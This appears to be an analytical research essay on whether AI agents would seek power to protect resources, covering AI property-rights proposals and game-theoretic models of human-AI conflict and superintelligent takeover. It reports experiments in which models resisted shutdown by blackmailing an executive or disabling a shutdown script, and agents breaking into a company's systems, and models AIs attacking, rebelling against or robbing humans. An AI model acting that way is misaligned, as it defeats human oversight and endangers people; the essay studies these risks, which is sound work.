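Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of serving it and then stopping, because a specialist that was never quite certain it had finished would keep accumulating power. He also says the argument fails for an "integrated" AI, which could become more powerful itself while keeping its original goal, but he leaves open whether such an AI is possible. An AI that could make exact copies of itself might also escape the problem, because the copies would have the same goal.

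The risk of seizure by humans weakens the result further. In Gans's jungle, an AI with no strength can't stop humans from taking its resources, yet he assumes that it will make some paperclips if it leaves the specialist off. Suppose it would make 100 if left alone, but there is a 60% chance that humans will shut it down before it makes any, so it can expect to make 40. If a specialist had an even chance of staying loyal and securing all 100, the AI could expect 50 by switching it on. Gans rules this out by assuming that the specialist is never loyal. With any chance of loyalty, an AI that expects to lose everything has little reason to hold back, like an owner in great danger making a desperate bid for power.

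### Oversight or expropriation?

It may seem wrong to call correcting an AI a seizure, because expropriation requires that the agent have a claim to what it controls, and an AI has no such claim in law. An employer who takes back a company credit card has not robbed the employee, and retraining a faulty model is part of a developer's job. Ohio's bill would make oversight a legal duty for the owners of many AI systems.

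It is also unclear whether an AI has a moral claim. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would not be the kind that justifies personhood. They add that almost any rights for AI, including the right to run companies without humans, would lead towards humans losing power. AI Frontiers opposes broad bans on AI personhood, but it also thinks today's language models probably don't warrant legal personhood.

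The objection is right that "expropriation" is the wrong word when an agent owns nothing. But the agent's incentive to resist depends on what it expects to lose, not on whether it deserves to keep it. An embezzler has a reason to bribe the auditor even though the money was never his. Slaveholders had no legitimate claim to own people, yet they had a strong reason to seek control of the Senate because they feared losing them.

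Legitimacy changes how humans should respond to the incentive. When a king threatens his subjects' property, the remedy may be to limit the king's power. If the "owner" is an AI agent that might be dangerous, the ability to stop it is valuable in itself, and humans have good reason not to promise that they won't use it. They may do better to give agents short tasks, or goals that an interruption wouldn't set back.

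Legitimacy could also affect the incentive directly, if developers can train an agent to accept correction. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to seeking power, even when power would serve its other goals. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers don't choose an agent's preferences at random, and they can train against attempts to resist oversight. It remains uncertain whether an agent trained this way would behave the same when it had a real opportunity to resist and believed nobody was watching.

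### What agents have done under threat

An agent can break into a system without trying to protect anything. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That is closer to a profit motive than to fear of loss.

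A much simpler experiment comes closer to showing protective behaviour. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to lock the ramps in place or take them away before the seekers could use them to get over the walls. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps and gained only by keeping them from the seekers. But these agents learned to do this by trial and error in a game, which tells us little about a language model that controls a budget.

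Anthropic tested 16 language models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model handled email at a fictional company, where it read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

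Some models also tried blackmail when their replacement would pursue the same goal. An agent that cared only about its goal would have lost nothing by being replaced. These models may have placed some value on continuing to run, or they may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. The scenario also made blackmail an obvious move. Claude Opus 4 chose it in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

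In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a chance to change the rule that threatened them. Each model worked through maths problems and was told partway through that a script would soon shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, repeated the test with instructions that made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the models no longer resisted shutdown. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete their task and had received conflicting orders.

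Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Palisade's isolates the effect of a risk of seizure. In both, the agent faced being shut down. It had no property that it could lose with a known probability, and it was not offered a choice between gaining more property and changing the rules. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

An experiment could test the argument by letting an agent manage a budget over many rounds, with a known chance of confiscation in each. The agent could spend money either on growth or on a vote to abolish confiscation, which would bring no other benefit. An agent with a protective motive should never pay for the vote when the chance of confiscation is zero. It should pay most when the risk is moderate, and less when it will probably lose the budget anyway. In a second version, the confiscated money would go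 to another agent with the same goal. If the first agent still paid to keep the money, it would be protecting its own control of the budget and not just its goal.

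## Whether legal property rights would make AI agents seek less power

An AI agent that owns nothing has little to lose by breaking the rules. Some scholars therefore propose giving capable agents the right to own property, hoping the agents would then trade with people instead of fighting them. But humans would still have the power to violate that right.

### Why each side might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI agents that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead, and are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals humans don't want. The company that owns such an agent wants all of its working time. If the agent's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to retrain the agent or switch it off, and the agent has a reason to resist. Because the police and the courts would side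 with the company, the agent has a reason to disable them too.

In the model, all humans are one player and all AIs are another. Each player can either attack, meaning it tries to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

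If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

The result depends on how the payoffs are ranked, which Salib and Goldstein assume. If war did so much damage that a surprise attack won only 2,500, each side would leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

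Threats of punishment don't help in this model, because the AIs already expect humans to switch them off. A right not to be deleted doesn't help much either. Suppose humans keep the AIs running but make them work for human ends. If the AIs don't fight back, humans would get 5,000 and could give the AIs 1,500 of it. The AIs would then do better to obey than to fight, and the humans would keep 3,500. But if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. The humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Even when a division would work, everything the AIs receive comes out of the humans' share, so the AIs have reason to doubt that the arrangement will last.

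### One trade, and then thousands

Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. A contract is worth little to an AI if anyone can take the payment away or threaten to destroy the AI to get better terms.

Suppose an AI has a vaccine formula worth 1 to the AI and 6 to a hospital, and the hospital offers computing time worth 3. In the paper's numbers, each side has 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do. Without an enforceable contract, a side that takes what it wants and gives nothing back gets 5, and the other gets 0. Neither side will risk going first, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, both end up with 2 after the cost of the lawsuit. Each side now gets 3 by keeping the bargain and only 2 by breaking it, so the trade goes ahead.

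No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since a breach might leave nobody to sue. The small trades are meant to secure the peace indirectly. An attack wins 5,000 but ends all trade, while each trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Humans would then respect the AIs' rights, and the AIs would leave humans alone, because both want to keep trading.

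This count ignores how much each side discounts future gains. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general only raise the number of trades needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts 1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 300, far less than a prize of 5,000. The result therefore depends on how much trade happens in a year. With a yearly discount factor β of 0.95, trade has to earn each side at least 250 a year to be worth as much as that prize. That is about 84 trades, which should be easy for machines that work around the clock. But nobody knows whether a year's real trade would be worth 5% of what an attack could win.

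Fear of an attack can also destroy the peace, because attacking is still the best response to being attacked. If future trade is worth 5,001 to each side, an AI should attack when it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the humans will. The threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 83% if it is worth 10,000. So trade must be worth a good deal more than the prize for the peace to be secure.

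For this reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could force a weak AI to work for them, so paying it instead would be a costly way to show that they intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these studies could delete or retrain the other, so the findings are only limited evidence about humans and AIs.

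### The fear of being next

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, describes a different reason for AIs to leave human property alone. If some AIs robbed humans, every other AI with savings would have reason to fear being robbed next. Owners would stop working and investing, so even an AI that kept its money would find little to buy. The argument applies even if humans have nothing left to sell and live entirely on what they own.

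His main example is Alaska, whose non-federal property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take all of it, and they would easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. Production collapsed, though two wars had also damaged the economy, and Lenin soon backed away from these policies.

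Assadi adds that if AIs had a right to wages, companies would recover training costs only if the AIs chose to repay them, so companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that want to. This is in tension with his main argument, because an AI that happily gives most of its earnings to its developer has little property to protect.

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument in a 2024 post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's now has to accept retraining or resist in secret. If it could earn money and spend it as it liked, it would have a lawful way to pursue those goals and less reason to hide them, though it would still have to believe that admitting to them was safe.

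Assadi says his argument depends on three conditions. The first is that no single AI becomes so dominant that it needs nobody else. An AI could become that dominant if AIs improved their own software at an accelerating rate, which requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He gives this a 5 to 10% chance, but calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

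The AIs must also coordinate imperfectly. If they could act as one, they could rob humans without fearing each other. Assadi expects that AIs, like people, will keep secrets and have trouble making binding commitments. Sharing their code wouldn't solve this, because neural networks are too opaque for anyone to tell from the code whether an AI will keep a promise.

Finally, AIs must develop gradually and work in the same organisations as people. As a warning, Assadi cites Tasmania, where British colonists in the nineteenth century met a far weaker society with which they shared no legal system, and took everything.

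Copying makes the first two conditions harder to meet. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies of one system would behave like a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. They also find it plausible that the first human-level system would crowd out investment in others. In that case, no AI would have to worry that its property would be seized next.

### Humans can repeal the rights

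Humans would write the law that protects AI property, and they could repeal it once the AIs had something worth taking. Suppose trade earns each side 500 a year, an attack would win the humans 5,000, and the discount factor β is 0.95. Respecting the AIs' rights is then worth 10,000 to the humans, twice as much as attacking. But if the AIs save everything they earn and trade doesn't grow, the amount humans could seize rises by 500 a year. It reaches 10,000 after ten years, and after that humans would gain more by attacking.

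If both sides can predict that date, the peace may fail much sooner. AIs that expect to lose everything in year ten have a reason to attack in year nine, which gives humans a reason to attack in year eight. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round. The rights are safer if trade grows as fast as the AIs' savings, or if the AIs spend what they earn.

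Some people worry that nobody could take the rights back once AIs had them. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would unite against AIs that had done something frightening, and that the rights would probably not stop them. This makes the rights safer for humans to grant but less valuable to an AI, which could lose its property because of what another AI did.

Property rights could therefore give an agent more to lose without making its property secure. Suppose a patient agent (β = 0.99) controls resources that yield 1 a year. It faces a 50% yearly risk of seizure without property rights, 5% with them, and 1% if it also has political power. These risks are invented to show how the agent's incentives change.

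| | No property rights | Property rights | Property rights, after its holdings have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what it controls | 2.0 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| What political power would add | 48.3 | 33.4 | 66.9 |
| Chance of success it needs to risk everything on a bid for power | 4% | 33% | 33% |

The defenders of property rights are correct that such rights would give the agent less reason to rebel. It should rebel even with a one-in-twenty chance of success if it has no rights, but only with a chance better than one in three if it has them, however rich it becomes.

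Unlike rebellion, lobbying puts only what the agent spends on it at risk, not the rest of its property. Once the agent's holdings have grown by about 45%, political power is worth more to it than before it had any rights. An impatient agent (β = 0.8) would need almost five times its original holdings to reach that point. So property rights could lead to fewer rebellions but more attempts to buy influence, especially by rich and patient agents.

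Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs from investing in political influence or weapons as a condition of their rights. This ban would protect humans if they could enforce it, but the AIs would then depend entirely on humans having reasons to respect those rights.

### What would stop humans from breaking the promise?

Humans would lose future trade with the AIs if they seized the AIs' property. But they might lose little if they could also seize the AIs and retrain them to do the same work without pay. The gains from trade therefore protect an AI best when humans can't get its work by force.

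Assadi's argument should also work in reverse, since a government that robs AIs might frighten human owners. History suggests that owners mostly fear for themselves when the victims resemble them. One of Assadi's cases is the Cherokee, many of whom had taken up modern farming with the American government's encouragement. President Jackson's administration broke its treaties with them and forced them off their land. Assadi says this hurt the United States because other Native nations then took American offers less seriously. But white landowners, some of whom gained from the removal, had little reason to fear for their own titles.

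After the United States abolished slavery without compensating slaveholders, owners of other property kept investing. Most people could see why abolition didn't threaten a farm or a factory. Humans could distinguish just as clearly between their own property and an AI's, and several American states have already done so in law.

Alaskans have political power, so their example can't show that owners are safe without a vote. They elect two senators, and the Constitution bars taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Their property may still be safe for the reason Assadi gives.

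Seizures also frighten people who do business with the victims. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants couldn't get it back and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Humans who had lent to AIs or owned companies with them could lose money in the same way, so they would have reason to oppose a seizure. But the Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade.

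An AI could also try to own things that are hard to confiscate, such as cryptocurrency, which only someone with a secret key can spend. But the agent has to store the key somewhere, and whoever runs its computer may be able to read it. If the agent did put its money where no one could seize it, courts couldn't collect fines from it either. Salib and Goldstein count on fines to make AIs obey the law, so humans would lose one of the main benefits of granting the rights.

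### Would AIs need political rights too?

If these protections are too weak, the argument from seizure implies that AIs with property would want a vote or a veto. Salib and Goldstein recognise that a future government could tax AIs so heavily that their property rights would be worthless. They reply that foreign companies and immigrants keep their property in many countries where they can't vote, because extortionate taxes would destroy the gains from trading with them. In their introduction, they call political rights "probably superfluous", though they later say that their framework makes no strong prediction about them.

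The comparison with foreigners is only partly reassuring. Foreigners can often go home, and their governments may complain on their behalf. Even so, Centerra lost its mine. An AI has no home country and may not be able to leave the computers it runs on.

Giving AIs the vote would be very risky for humans, since copies of one agent could soon outnumber them. A narrower right would be a veto over laws that confiscate AI property, like the one that protected Zimbabwe's white farmers for ten years. But one way to stop a dangerous AI is to cut off its money and computing power, and the AI could call that confiscation. If humans decided which laws the veto covered, the AI would still have to trust them. If AIs decided, humans might be unable to stop them. The AIs would also have good reason to make the veto permanent.

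Another reason for caution, according to Salib and Goldstein, is that insofar as political rights decide who gets public money, AIs would gain from them at humans' expense. AIs would then have reason to doubt that humans would keep granting those rights. Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep secrets would make humans less safe.

A less dangerous arrangement might be for humans to own part of every company that an AI runs. These shareholders would lose money if the government confiscated the company, and they could vote against confiscation. Porfirio Díaz similarly protected Mexico's banks by giving powerful governors a share of the profits. The AI would gain some protection without having political rights. However, it might choose shareholders for their influence, and they would then lobby for it. The shareholders could also support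 a law that took only the AI's share.

### When the AI holds the power

An AI strong enough to overpower humanity would face the opposite problem, because humans couldn't trust its promise to spare their property. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when such an AI would choose not to take everything. In the model, the AI is far more capable than any human and doesn't value human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc it needs.

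| Situation | What restrains the AI | What happens to humans if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | The punishment costs the AI more than it gains | The AI buys their zinc |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Humans can move production to a rival's territory | The AI takes part of their zinc |
| One AI rules and nobody can escape | People who lose everything produce less later | The AI taxes them |
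| The AI has only one chance to deal with humans | Humans produce a surplus only if the AI pays first | The AI pays in advance |

In the first situation, humans can credibly threaten to punish the AI only if punishing it would harm them less than the theft does. If a theft does 10 units of harm and punishing it would do 15, humans will not punish it. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime. But an AI that understood this could repeatedly commit thefts of that size, so humans would need a way to commit themselves to punishing small thefts.

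When humans can flee, the AI compares one large theft with many smaller ones. Suppose it can take 100 once and then 10 a year from those who stay behind, or take 40 every year without driving anyone away. It chooses the smaller amount if

β(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that β must be at least 0.67. If competition from rival AIs reduces the sustainable amount from 40 to 20, the AI needs a β of at least 0.89. Competition therefore lowers what humans pay but makes the AI more tempted to rob them outright, just as an easy escape makes a human ruler less trustworthy. Thompson also assumes that at least one rival takes less. If the AIs colluded, humans would have nowhere better to go.

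The same formula applies to a single AI that rules everywhere, except that the 10 is now what people still produce after it has robbed them. Thompson borrows the idea from Olson's work on settled dictators. A digital mind has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient, but it may still expect to lose power. If its β is 0.95 and there is a 40% chance each year that a rival replaces it, it gives next year's taxes a weight of only 0.57, so it takes everything now.

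Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, because a powerful, short-sighted AI would rob humans instead of taxing them. Yet a short horizon also makes an agent less likely to seek power in the first place, so this training may reduce the risk that an AI takes power while increasing the harm it would do if it succeeded.

Even a patient ruler might treat people terribly. Thompson accepts that the AI could enslave humans, but argues that it would have no interest in needless cruelty and might provide food, healthcare and education to keep them productive. American slaveholders also had a long-term stake in the output of the people they enslaved, and whipped them to make them work harder.

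The fourth situation draws on research into bandits in precolonial west central Africa. An AI that can raid people only once will steal any surplus it finds, so people produce just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, but it can pay for it in advance. If it would get 50 from the zinc after a delay and 30 from ignoring humans, it pays when β is at least 0.6. People don't need to organise a strike, because anyone who produces a surplus before being paid loses it.

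The model's payoffs suggest that humans are no worse off here than under the taxing monopolist, contrary to what Thompson says, because the AI now either pays them or leaves them alone. This result assumes that the AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but can't force them to work. It also assumes that the AI can't take back its advance, so payment in medicine that people use at once would be safer than payment in gold.

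The last three situations all assume that the AI wants what humans produce. Suppose instead that, after taking everything, the AI could use the land and energy for its own machines and earn 50 a year rather than 10. It would then choose taxes of 40 a year only if β were at least 1.2, which is impossible. The more the AI cares about the future, the more it gains from replacing people, so its patience no longer protects them.

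Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein rely on the same idea. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason.

But people use up land, food and energy just by staying alive, whereas the accountant doesn't use up the lawyer's time that way. Human safety would therefore depend on which resource the AI was short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if energy is what limits the AI, because it would then do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve. If it were short of advanced computer chips instead, it could gain by hiring people, who don't need such chips to live.

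Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm. But an AI that needs nothing from humans has no reason to accept their money. Assadi's argument could still apply in that case, because it relies on AIs' fear of one another, but it would fail if the AIs could agree to rob only humans.
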